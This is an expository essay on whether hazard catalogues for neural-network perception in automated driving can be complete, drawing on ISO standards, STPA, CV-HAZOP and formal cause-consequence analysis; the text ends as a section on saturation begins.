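# What it could mean to call a catalogue of machine-learning hazards complete

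## What a perception hazard catalogue lists and what "complete" would mean

A hazard catalogue for machine learning is a list of things that can make a trained component contribute to harm. Engineers have drawn up several for automated driving, where neural networks handle perception. The networks turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the road, including its lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signs, and planning software uses that description to steer and brake. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Developers supply labelled examples rather than writing out the network's behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit the labels well enough.

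Such a network can miss a pedestrian even when every chip works and every line of code runs as written. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against harm from hardware or software failures. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning protection against harm from a system that has not failed but is not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI perception needs ISO 21448 as well because ISO 26262 does not address these performance limits.

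### From a gap in training to a missed stop sign

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) sets out a chain of causes that ends in harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by four engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, adds a link to the start of that chain and illustrates the extended chain with a road sign.

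Suppose a car approaches a stop sign of an unfamiliar design, perhaps an old pattern that survives on a few rural roads. The *safety concern* is that the detector's training images included no signs like this one. Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as a source of a *functional insufficiency*, which is a weakness in what a fault-free component can do. Here the weakness is that the detector does not generalise from the stop signs in its training set to this one. The weakness has no effect as long as the car meets only familiar signs. The appearance of the old sign is the *triggering condition*, the circumstance in the scene that activates the weakness. The detector then reports no stop sign, and this wrong output is the *output insufficiency*. If nothing downstream corrects the report, the car enters the junction without stopping, which is the *hazardous behaviour*.

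The chain can break at any step. The network may classify the unfamiliar sign correctly by luck. It may also mistake the sign for another that requires stopping, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that the car then stops anyway. ISO distinguishes weaknesses that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only together with a weakness elsewhere. If the car also has a map that marks the stop line, missing the sign is hazardous only where the map is wrong too.

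The standard defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. A hole in the training data is several steps away from that, so most entries in a "hazard catalogue" are causes of hazards rather than hazards themselves. The standard also divides functional insufficiencies into specification gaps and performance limits. Its example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out. The old stop sign could therefore be either, depending on whether the specification required the car to handle it.

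A catalogue lists the causes of a missed sign as well as the miss itself because different causes need different remedies. In a second example from Abrecht and colleagues, the network misses a stop sign because someone has put up an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to fool the network. The output insufficiency is the same, but the safety concern is now brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change a great deal when its input changes in ways that don't affect the meaning. Training on such patches may help with brittleness, but it does nothing for the rural sign, where a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs would be more useful.

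### The operating domain and the open world

The rural sign counts against the car only if the car is supposed to drive where the sign is. A driving system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work. The definition that Abrecht and colleagues take from SAE International, the engineers' association, includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. ISO clarifies that "designed" here means "specified", so an ODD is something people have written, such as "divided highways with clear lane markings, at moderate speed".

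The environment inside those limits is still an *open world*, meaning that it changes over time and nobody can list its relevant contents in advance. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which the makers of many detection datasets had not foreseen. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. A specification that reads "urban roads, by day" has the same wording after scooters arrive, and there are limits to how detailed anyone could have made it.

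### Three published catalogues

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, also at Bosch, listed nine safety concerns in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). Their definition is somewhat wider than the one above because it includes black-box traits that make safety hard to assess, as well as the direct causes of functional insufficiencies. A network that no one can interpret doesn't necessarily miss more stop signs, but its engineers will find it harder to work out why it misses them. In 2024 Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first list, expanded the nine concerns to fourteen and sorted them into four categories.

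| Category (2024) | Concern (2024) | Counterpart (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Data a poor approximation of the real world |
| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Data a poor approximation of the real world |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Distributional shift over time |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Inadequate separation of test and training data |
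| Data and data set preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Dependence on labelling quality |
| Data and data set preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | Data a poor approximation of the real world |
| Data and data set preparation | Domain mismatch | Data a poor approximation of the real world |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | None |
| Network characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Unreliable confidence information |
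| Network characteristics | Brittleness | Brittleness |
| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Incomprehensible behaviour |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | None |
| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics |
| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |

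Six of the nine entries changed little beyond their wording. One broad entry about data became four narrower ones, two others grew in scope, and two are new. The 2020 list treated training as a black box, so it had no entry for problems that start there, for example with the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. A standard loss function does not reflect that mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

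Willers and colleagues call their list "concise", which is a modest claim about its coverage. They write that releasing a driving system requires a comprehensive argument that all concerns related to its safety "are identified, understood and mitigated", but they do not say that their nine entries meet this standard. In discussing tests, they also say that the unknown problems of an open world can only come to light by chance.

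Abrecht and colleagues go further and call their list "comprehensive and refined", the product of discussions among safety experts. They limit it to perception networks that are trained with supervision (including semi- and self-supervised variants), have no recurrence or feedback loops, and describe the scene in detail. Networks that give one label to a whole image are out of scope. They also assume that nobody makes major changes to the system, such as adding a new type of sensor, and that people use it as intended. They leave aside the further challenges of end-to-end driving, in which a single model covers everything from sensor data to a planned path. *DriveSafer* (2026) describes end-to-end models as increasingly popular, so that exclusion matters more than it did in 2024.

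Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) use a more recent and much shorter list in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. It has five limitations of neural networks: lack of generalization, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They took the five from a 2020 paper by Sämann and colleagues. They also considered a list of properties in a standard on AI in road vehicles, which they found too broad for perception, and another in an ISO technical report, which they found too far from the technical behaviour of networks. They state that the field has no common taxonomy. For each limitation they derive a hazard and a safety goal, and they rate the risks by their own judgement. They cover only camera-based perception, and they say they aim to point out high-risk areas that deserve investigation, not to quantify the risks exhaustively.

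The unfamiliar stop sign fits a category in all three lists. It falls under poor approximation of the real world in 2020, under insufficient coverage of the ODD in 2024, and under lack of generalization in 2026. But none of the three groups claims that its list has a category for every relevant problem. A list can be comprehensive, meaning broad, and still lack an entry, but a single missing entry makes it incomplete.

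### The general form of a completeness claim

A claim that a list is complete says that every relevant item in some universe $U$ is covered by some entry of the list $L$:

$$\text{for every } u \in U:\quad u \text{ is relevant} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some entry } \ell \in L \text{ covers } u.$$

The formula has no definite meaning until someone specifies what belongs to the universe, which of its members are relevant, when an entry covers one, and how coarse the entries are. A toy example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a team lists three things that make its stop-sign detector miss signs: low sun, a partly hidden sign, and worn paint.

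**The universe.** Let $U$ contain every circumstance that can make the detector miss a stop sign. Then the claim of completeness is false, and the old rural sign, clean and in full view at noon, is a counterexample. Now let $U$ contain only the causes of the 40 misses logged on last year's test drives, and suppose that low sun accounts for 21 of them, hidden signs for 12 and worn paint for 7. Then the claim is true, but it covers only those logged misses, so it will stay true however many rural signs the car misses next year.

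Completeness also depends on which circumstances count as relevant. In the wide universe, we could count a circumstance as relevant only if it affects more than one stop sign in ten thousand. The three entries are then complete again if old designs, adversarial patches and everything else off the list are each rarer than that. This cut-off may not be sensible, since Abrecht and colleagues warn that rare events of high severity can matter as much for safety as frequent, milder ones.

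Real projects make cuts of this sort. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) set out how to argue for the safety of a driverless regional train. They exclude adversarial attacks from what its track detector must withstand, mainly because the project's risk analysis found the likelihood of such an attacker negligible. Willers and colleagues, writing about cars, single out adversarial patches because an attacker can change the street scene without hacking the vehicle. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the same list would still be complete without its entry on attacks.

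**Coverage.** Whether an entry covers a circumstance depends on what "cover" means. Suppose the catalogue lists "a partly hidden sign", and snow sticks to half of a stop sign. The entry covers this if covering means that its words apply. But covering could instead require that the tests written for the entry would expose the failure. By that definition, if all the test pictures show signs behind branches and parked vans, the entry may well not cover the snowy sign.

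The stricter reading is the one that matters for safety, and it is harder to satisfy. Schnitzer and colleagues break "lack of robustness" down into six conditions they can test: sensor noise, bad lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partial occlusion, and geometrical transformations of the image. "Lack of robustness" could refer to any disturbance, but the evidence covers only these six kinds. They concede that it is difficult to claim the list is complete, and they add a separate search for unknown conditions.

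Whether a catalogue is complete depends on its grain, or how specific its entries are. If the team replaced its three entries with "something about the light", "something about the sign" and "something about the car", the old rural sign, the patch and the snow would all be covered, and the claim of completeness would be true of the wide universe on the loose reading of coverage. A single entry, "the detector gets a stop sign wrong", would make the claim true whatever happened on the road. But the claim would then be trivial, because an engineer who read the list would learn nothing about what to test. Adding an entry for "anything else", or defining $U$ as whatever the list contains, would also make the claim trivial.

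Abrecht and colleagues' own text provides much of what a completeness claim for the 2024 catalogue would need. The universe would be the sources of functional insufficiency in the kind of perception networks they describe, and a source would be relevant if it could contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. They chose the grain so that engineers could reuse work on a concern across projects, which favours broad entries. Coverage is the weak point, because a broad entry such as "insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD" includes the rural stop sign by description but doesn't ensure that anyone will collect a picture of it.

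### Why a safety argument needs the claim

Engineers could avoid these problems by treating catalogues as reminders, a role many catalogues serve well. The problems arise when engineers organize a *safety case* around a list. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

Schnitzer and colleagues propose to build part of a safety case this way. The team collects the safety concerns that apply to its system, breaks each one down into goals, turns the goals into checkable requirements, and then measures and improves the system until it meets them all. If this succeeds for every concern, the team has shown that the system is free of the listed problems. To conclude that it is free of the problems that AI brings with it, the team needs one more premise, that the list omits nothing relevant. Schnitzer and colleagues say that a comprehensive list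 "lays the foundation" for their method. They also say that the list is extensible and that teams should add new concerns as they come to light. This is sound advice, and in giving it they admit that the premise may be false on the day the team signs the safety case. They acknowledge that their method gives no estimate of the probability of harm, and they regard it as one component among several.

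Identifying every hazard was difficult before neural networks, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats it as a common challenge in hazard analysis. ISO 26262 makes it a formal duty. A team pairs each hazard with the situations in which it could lead to an accident, then rates each pair for the severity of the injuries, the exposure to the situation and the ability of the people involved to avert the accident. The ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D or, for the mildest combinations, the label QM (quality management), which is outside the scale. The team then writes safety goals, which are the top-level safety requirements. According to *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024), each identified hazard with an ASIL has at least one safety goal. An unidentified hazard has none,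 so the team derives no requirements or tests from it.

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) explains that a function's safety goals are complete if fulfilling all of them implies that the function is functionally safe. The 2018 edition of the standard explicitly requires a document arguing that the goals are complete and consistent, and reviewers with the highest degree of independence that the standard defines must examine it. The requirements are this strict because everything later in development depends on the goals. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) similarly describes the whole safety case as the argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence satisfies them.

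This demand applies to goals for the whole vehicle, which ISO 26262 frames around malfunctions, so it does not carry over directly to a catalogue of safety concerns. A goal such as "the car does not pass a stop sign without stopping" does not specify causes. A set of goals could therefore be complete even if the list of reasons why a network might miss the sign had many gaps. Those gaps matter at the next step, when the team has to show that the network lets the car meet the goal.

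The relevance threshold can also exclude a serious hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a driver-assistance feature that allows hands-off driving on suitable roads. Perception software can misclassify a road as suitable, and the driver then lets go of the wheel where the car needs steering. Under ISO 26262, their analysis gave this hazard the label QM because the driver remains responsible, so a list of hazards with an ASIL would be complete without it. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same feature posed a hazard that could cause severe injuries and required an assessment of the remaining risk.

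Warg and colleagues think that a conventional function used by a human driver involves few enough situations to bound. For an automated driving system, they consider the number virtually infinite unless its operating domain is very limited. The premise that a list is complete is therefore hardest to support for the systems that rely most on neural networks. Engineers can defend it in four ways. They can argue that the scheme that generated the list has no gaps, so every case within the scheme's terms falls under an entry. They can compare independently compiled lists and show that further lists no longer add entries. They can gather the specific reasons for doubting completeness and argue that they have answered them. Or they can claim only that the list covers what is relevant within a defined operating domain.

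## Completeness because the listing scheme leaves no gaps

To defend its hazard list, a team can point to the rule that produced it. This rule, the *generative scheme*, divides everything that might happen into cells, which the team examines one by one. The scheme has *closure* if the cells leave no gaps in the scheme's own terms.

The argument from closure is a proof by cases, with the advantage that it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. At any moment a car is either braking or not braking, and no new type of road user can add a third possibility. Engineers who have dealt with both cases have therefore covered everything these terms can express.

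Some older methods, such as fault trees, offer no such assurance. Analysts start from an unwanted event and work backwards through its causes, then the causes of those causes. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, objects that analysts have no systematic way to find the causes at any level and no rule for when to stop. He cites a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that left out the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice a warning. In a closed scheme, the cells are fixed before analysts consider causes, and the analysis ends when every cell has an answer.

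### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Thomas was writing about System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats safety as a control problem. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, that send commands to the processes they control and receive feedback from them. An *unsafe control action* is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) sort these actions into four categories, using an aircraft's automatic brake as their main example. The last column of the table applies the same categories to a car.

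| Category | Aircraft brake | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No braking during the landing roll | No braking while a pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Provided | Braking during a normal take-off; too little or lopsided braking on landing | Hard braking on an empty road with a lorry close behind; braking too gently for the pedestrian |
| Wrong time or order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Braking starts when the car can no longer stop in time |
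| Wrong duration | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Braking ends while the pedestrian is still in front of the car |

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete" and say that no other category exists. They give no derivation beside the claim, but one is easy to reconstruct. Take a single context, such as a pedestrian standing in the road ahead. The controller either issues a brake command or does not. If it does, the command has a content $a$ (how hard to brake, and on which wheels), a start time $s$ and an end time $e$. Let $F$ be the set of commands $(a, s, e)$ that are safe in this context. Any unsafe behaviour of the controller then meets exactly one of these conditions:

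1. The controller issues no command although the context calls for one (not provided).
2. It issues $(a, s, e)$, and $F$ contains no command with content $a$ (provided).
3. $F$ contains commands with content $a$, but none that starts at $s$ (wrong time or order).
4. $F$ contains a command with content $a$ that starts at $s$, but that command ends at some time other than $e$, and $(a, s, e)$ itself is not in $F$ (wrong duration).

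Each condition covers cases that the earlier ones leave out, and the four together cover every case. If the controller brakes in bursts, each burst counts as a separate command, and the earlier bursts are part of the context of the later ones.

The four categories are exhaustive, but so are other partitions, and the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Leveson and Thomas point out that some brakes work through two separate commands, one to start braking and one to stop. Neither command has a duration, so the fourth category does not apply, and releasing the brake too soon becomes a "stop" command given at the wrong time. In his formal treatment of 2012, Thomas uses only two types, "provided" and "not provided", and adds questions about timing afterwards.

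Suppose a car's neural network misses a pedestrian, and the planning software therefore never brakes. The planner failed to provide the brake command while a pedestrian was in the car's path, so the event belongs under "not provided", whether the cause was a low sun, the pedestrian's unusual costume or a broken camera. The category covers every miss that keeps the car from braking, including misses for reasons nobody has thought of.

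The listing scheme can leave no gaps because its entries name no causes. Leveson and Thomas forbid analysts to include them. For example, "Autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off" is a correct entry. An entry saying that Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing is incorrect, because the context must be the true state of the world. The controller's mistaken belief belongs to a later step of the analysis.

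The proof also covers only what the controller commands. If the planner orders the car to brake and the brakes do not respond, the command was fine and none of the four categories applies. In 2012 Thomas worded the first category more broadly, to include a required command that the system does not follow. The handbook leaves that case to the later step, so both versions are exhaustive, but over different sets of cases.

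When they introduce STPA, Leveson and Thomas make the much larger claim that bringing software and human operators into the analysis ensures that it includes "all potential causal factors in losses". The proof by cases does not support this claim, because it concerns commands and not their causes. They also report that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the other methods found and many more. These results are a good reason to use STPA, but they don't show that it finds every scenario.

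### Where the contexts come from

Leveson and Thomas allow any number of entries under each category, including none, because a command can be unsafe in many contexts. A list of unsafe control actions is therefore complete only if the list of contexts is also complete.

Thomas addressed this in 2012 by making the contexts part of the scheme. He writes each hazardous control action as a combination $(S, T, CA, C)$, where $S$ is the controller, $T$ is the type (provided or not provided), $CA$ is the command and $C$ is the context. A context assigns a value to each of several variables. For the automatic doors of a train, three of the variables are whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Each has two values, which makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ contexts. A computer can generate every combination of controller, type, command and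 context, and engineers then remove the harmless ones. Thomas describes their work as trimming, because the generated list already contains every hazardous control action.

The guarantee holds only for the hazards, controllers, commands, variables and possible values of each variable that the team supplies. The variables come from the hazards. One hazard on Thomas's list is that the doors close on a person in the doorway, so whether the doorway is clear becomes a fourth variable. This variable matters when the train is standing at a platform, there is no emergency, and the controller does not open the doors. Thomas rates that situation harmless if the doorway is clear and hazardous if someone is caught in it.

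If the team had left that hazard off its list, the doorway variable would not exist, the two rows would merge into one, and the team would probably have marked the merged row harmless. Every cell would still have an answer, and the grid would still be closed.

Even where the cells are right, the answers in them can depend on assumptions about the rest of the system. Thomas rates opening the doors of a moving train in an emergency as hazardous, but notes that this assumes passengers can escape into the next car. On a train with only one car, the same cell might need a different answer.

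The grid for a driving system depends on its inputs in the same way. The variable "a pedestrian is in the car's path" is either true or false, which covers every case. But if the team's hazards mention only people and vehicles, the grid has no variable for a mattress that has fallen off a van. The team could replace the variable with "something is in the path that the car must not hit", which would cover the mattress. It would still have to work out what counts as "something", which is much of what the perception network has to decide.

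### Extending the scheme to causes

The later step of STPA, in which analysts look for the causes of unsafe control actions, long had no comparable structure. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the process for control actions works well but the one for causal scenarios "feels ad-hoc". His answer is to split the scenarios according to where in the control loop things go wrong:

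- Class 1: the controller receives feedback that correctly indicates the situation, and still acts unsafely.
- Class 2: the feedback does not adequately indicate the situation.
- Class 3: the controller acts properly, but the process receives something else.
- Class 4: the process receives the proper command, but does not behave accordingly.

The reasoning is again a proof by cases. Information travels around the loop from the process to the controller and back, so if the outcome is unsafe, there must be a point where things first went wrong. Pairing each of the four classes with each of the four categories of control action gives a table of sixteen cells, each with standard wording for the analyst to complete.

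A missed pedestrian fits into one of the classes wherever the analyst draws the controller's boundary, but the boundary determines which one. If the controller is the planning software alone, the network is part of the feedback path, and the scenario falls into class 2 because the feedback does not indicate a pedestrian who is there. If the controller includes the network, the camera images may show the pedestrian clearly, and the scenario falls into class 1.

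The analysts then have to ask why the network missed the pedestrian, and here the scheme becomes open-ended. Thomas offers two ways to answer. The simpler is to ask experts on the system. He reproduces lists of answers from real projects, some of which took the experts under 15 minutes. The lists end in "Etc.", and he labels several of them as examples and "not a checklist". The more rigorous way uses a generic model of a controller, which has responsibilities, a decision procedure, beliefs about the process, a way of updating those beliefs, internal states and other inputs. The analyst looks for a cause in each part. This should prompt better questions, but Thomas's list of common causes based on the model also ends in "Etc." Somebody would still have to think of an incomplete set of training images as a possible cause, much as they would with a fault tree.

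One of Thomas's goals is to give reviewers a way to check scenarios for completeness and find gaps. He writes that the structure "can enable mathematical proofs" of properties such as coverage, but he does not present a proof that the detailed causes are complete. He lists fourteen applications, from nuclear power to software at Google, and reports that in every one the new process found critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. This is strong evidence that the structure helps, even though it comes from the method's developer. It also means that the earlier lists for all fourteen systems had gaps, and a later method might find gaps in the new lists too.

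A team can sometimes do without the detailed causes. In an earlier set of slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) advises analysts to look for solutions to the broad scenarios first and to refine only those for which they find none. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook vibration in the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines in mid-air. A mechanical lock that prevented engine shutdown until the craft was on the ground would have worked whatever the cause of the software's error. When one remedy covers a whole class of scenarios, the list only has to be complete at the level of classes. But Thomas analysed the lander with hindsight, and remedies that work regardless of the cause are harder to find for a network that has to recognise pedestrians.

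### A grid for computer vision

STPA starts with commands and covers perception only through the feedback. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues built a grid for perception itself. They wanted a way to choose test images. There are about $10^{739811}$ possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels, too many to test, and nobody knows how to define mathematically the set of all images that show a tree. They therefore decided to list what makes images difficult, and called each such difficulty a *visual hazard*. They aimed to create an "exhaustive checklist" that engineers could use to ensure that their test data were complete.

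They adapted the hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a plant into parts and list the parameters of each part, such as the flow through a pipe. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of *guide words*, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and ask what each combination could mean. For example, "no flow" might mean that a valve is closed, and "reverse flow" might mean that a pump has failed.

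To do this for computer vision, Zendel and colleagues used the flow of information in place of the plant. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and strikes objects, perhaps several in turn. Some of it reaches a camera, which converts it into digital data, and an algorithm extracts information from the data. At each stage, information can be lost or distorted, and a hazard is any circumstance that causes such a loss. The analysts assign each hazard to the place where the loss first occurs. They drew on information theory, sampling theory and the equation graphics programmers use to simulate how light travels through a scene.

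The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Between them, these have 52 parameters. The authors used the seven standard guide words of a HAZOP and added five about space, such as "close/remote", and five about time, such as "early/late". The grid therefore has $52 \times 17 = 884$ cells. Three of the published entries show how a cell turns into a hazard:

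| Location and parameter | Guide word | Experts' reading | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The source shines more strongly than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The algorithm cannot reliably match points between two images |
| Several objects, positions | Spatial periodic | The objects stand in a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one object with another |

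The four authors, all at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, worked with other experts from Siemens, Fraunhofer, Heidelberg and their own institute. The contributors had expertise in testing, analysis and computer vision. Several of them went through the cells separately, then compared and discussed their results. At least three of the authors covered each location. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. There are more entries than cells because some cells yielded several readings, though others yielded none.

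Zendel and colleagues then tried the list on stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by matching points between the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to the task and 552 not applicable. They could not decide about the other 106 from the existing test data. The experts then searched three well-known datasets for the 289 relevant hazards. The most they found was 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, a set of street scenes. They found 57 and 34 in two sets from the Middlebury benchmark.

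Six stereo algorithms were also run on the data. In all 18 pairings of an algorithm with a dataset, the error rate was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high in the image areas that the experts had marked as hazardous as in the images as a whole. The KITTI figures are less reliable because more than half of its pixels had no known true distance.

This experiment is good evidence that the entries describe real difficulties. It provides little evidence about whether the list is exhaustive, because the experts marked only hazards already on it. To test completeness, one would start from the algorithms' errors and check whether the list has an entry for each.

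The paper doesn't treat the list as closed. It requires the parameters of each location to be adequate to characterise it, because with too few the analysis would probably contain gaps. It also describes the checklist as not final, with updates planned to add lessons from tests and from systems already in use. These statements are hard to reconcile with the word "exhaustive" unless the word refers to the grid, where it is accurate because the contributors went through all 884 cells.

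### Model, grid and reading

A circumstance in the world has to pass through three stages before it becomes an entry in a list like this:

$$\text{circumstance} \xrightarrow{\ \text{model}\ } \text{deviation of a parameter} \xrightarrow{\ \text{grid}\ } \text{cell} \xrightarrow{\ \text{reading}\ } \text{entry}$$

The list includes a circumstance only if the model contains a parameter that the circumstance affects, the grid contains a cell for the resulting deviation, and the experts think of the circumstance when they reach that cell. Suppose 200 circumstances matter, the model can express 180 of them, and the experts recognise 150 of those. Even if the grid has cells for all 180, the list covers only 75 percent of the circumstances that matter.

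Closure is a property of the grid, so it can be proved. Anyone can check that 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 pairs and that the analysts looked at every pair.

The model's completeness, by contrast, is a claim about the world. The seven locations in CV-HAZOP follow the path of information from the scene to the algorithm, and none of them is the training set or its labelling. Both Bosch lists have an entry on label quality. In CV-HAZOP, poor labels could come up only if an analyst happened to think of them while considering one of the algorithm's parameters. Proving that the model omits nothing would require a complete description of everything that affects perception, and such a description would make the model unnecessary.

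How a cell is interpreted depends on who reads it. For example, the old rural stop sign, which the car's detector has never seen, falls under the cell that combines an object's texture with the guide word "other than", meaning complete substitution. One expert might read this cell as "the sign has an unfamiliar design". Another might think of a poster showing a life-sized pedestrian and record only that. The cell would then have an entry, but the entry would not cover the rural sign. Zendel and colleagues count a combination as meaningless if no contributor found an interpretation for it, so an empty cell shows only that nobody thought of one. Having several people read each cell makes such omissions less likely, though colleagues with similar training may overlook the same things.

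STPA has the same three parts. The model is the diagram of controllers and commands, together with the hazards and variables. The grid, which is the part described as "provably complete", combines every type of control action with every context. The reading is the engineers' judgement of which combinations are dangerous.

### What a formal model adds

A computer can take over the reading if the model is formal. *Formal safety analysis of a radio-based railroad crossing using deductive cause-consequence analysis* (Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn, 2005) describes a level crossing system as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. An approaching train sends a radio request to the crossing, which closes its barriers and reports back. The model has about 1,100 states. The hazard is that a train passes while the crossing is not secured.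 The six possible failures include faulty brakes, lost radio messages and an imprecise odometer.

Let $\Delta$ be the set of all listed failures and $H$ the hazard. Ortmeier and colleagues call a subset $\Gamma$ of $\Delta$ *critical* if the model allows a run in which $H$ occurs and no failure outside $\Gamma$ has happened before it:

$$SYS \models E(\lambda \text{ until } H), \qquad \lambda = \bigwedge_{\delta \in \Delta \setminus \Gamma} \neg\delta .$$

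A critical set is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets is critical. The analysis is complete once it has identified every minimal critical set. Their theorem states that, if the analysis is complete, preventing one failure in each minimal critical set prevents the hazard.

To prove this, suppose the hazard occurs in some run anyway. The set of all failures that happened before it is critical by definition, so it contains a minimal critical set, and every failure in that set has happened. But the engineers had prevented one of those failures, which is a contradiction. The proof requires that no minimal critical set is empty. If the empty set is critical, the hazard can occur without any failure, and the design itself is wrong.

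This completeness result is very strong, and its premises are explicit. Ortmeier and colleagues assume that the lists of hazards and failures have already been supplied, and they suggest HAZOP as one way to obtain them. The theorem guarantees that no combination of listed failures is overlooked, but a failure missing from both the list and the model could still go unnoticed.

*Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis (DCCA)* (Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn, 2005) describes a second application, to the height control of the Elbe tunnel in Hamburg. Overhigh vehicles fit only into the newest of the tunnel's four tubes, and a system of light barriers, overhead detectors and timers stops the traffic if one of them heads for another tube. The analysis began with twelve kinds of failure. It first found that the empty set of failures was critical, meaning that a vehicle could hit the tunnel entrance even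 if everything worked as designed. This could happen if two overhigh vehicles passed the first light barrier side by side and then travelled at very different speeds.

They dealt with the problem by adding the simultaneous passage to the list as a thirteenth failure, because traffic rules require such vehicles to keep to the right-hand lane. Thirteen failures have $2^{13} = 8192$ subsets. Any set that contains a critical set is itself critical, so 18 proofs, which a computer completed in a few minutes, settled all 8,192 cases. Five of the failures, including the simultaneous passage, were each enough on their own to allow a collision.

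The formal analysis could find a gap in the list of failures because its model allowed two vehicles to drive side by side. If the model had only allowed vehicles to pass in single file, the same procedure would have certified the shorter list as complete.

Engineers could apply the theorem to a car by adding a failure called "the network misses the pedestrian", which is present or absent at any moment. The computer could then show which other failures must coincide with a miss to cause a collision, and that would be valuable. The reasons for the miss would remain outside the proof, as they do in STPA. To include them, the engineers would need a formal model of how pedestrians can look to the network, and nobody can write one for an open world.

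### Checking a scheme against events

Since no proof covers the model or the human reading, engineers have to test both against what actually happens. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981), an early attempt from the Danish laboratory Risø, used a theoretical framework for discussing completeness to investigate a risk-analysis procedure in practice, while a chemical plant was being built and operated. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982), from a related Risø project, analysed a batch distillation unit at several stages of its design and construction. Such work lets analysts compare their predictions with what builders and operators encounter.

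A chemical plant is a favourable setting for such a test because its owners decide what goes into it and have drawings of the pipes. A procedure that missed few hazards there could still miss many on public roads, where relevant conditions change without anyone having to approve them.

Taylor also says that an analyst should be able to expect to know which types of hazard the analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated. This is a more modest demand than a list with no omissions, and it is the basis of the best defence of closed schemes. Even if the grid guarantees little about the world, it shows reviewers which cells the analysts filled, which they dismissed and which they never reached. A fault tree or a brainstormed list has no empty cells to show reviewers what was left uninvestigated.

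Experience with CV-HAZOP supports this reply. When Zendel and colleagues compared the three datasets with their list, they could name whole groups of hazards missing from all of them, including many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor. These gaps would have been hard to notice from the images alone. Each missing entry also served as a rough specification for a new test image.

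STPA has further checks that can expose errors in the model. If an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas say a hazard may be missing from the list. They also say that an analyst who mistakes a command for feedback when drawing the control diagram will miss it in the search for unsafe commands, but should find the same scenarios in the later search for faulty feedback. A reviewer can also ask the team a specific question about each simplification in the model.

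These checks work on problems that leave some trace in the analysis, such as a command drawn in the wrong place in the diagram or an unexamined cell in the grid. A parameter that nobody included has no cell, so a reviewer has no blank to find. A reading that nobody thought of is just as hard to see when the cell already has another entry. To find either kind of omission, the team has to look outside its own scheme, for instance at a list that other people drew up in a different way.

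## Completeness because independent lists stop adding entries

If several teams list hazards separately, using different methods, and the later lists only repeat the earlier ones, there is probably little left to find. *Saturation* is the point at which further independent sources add no new entries.

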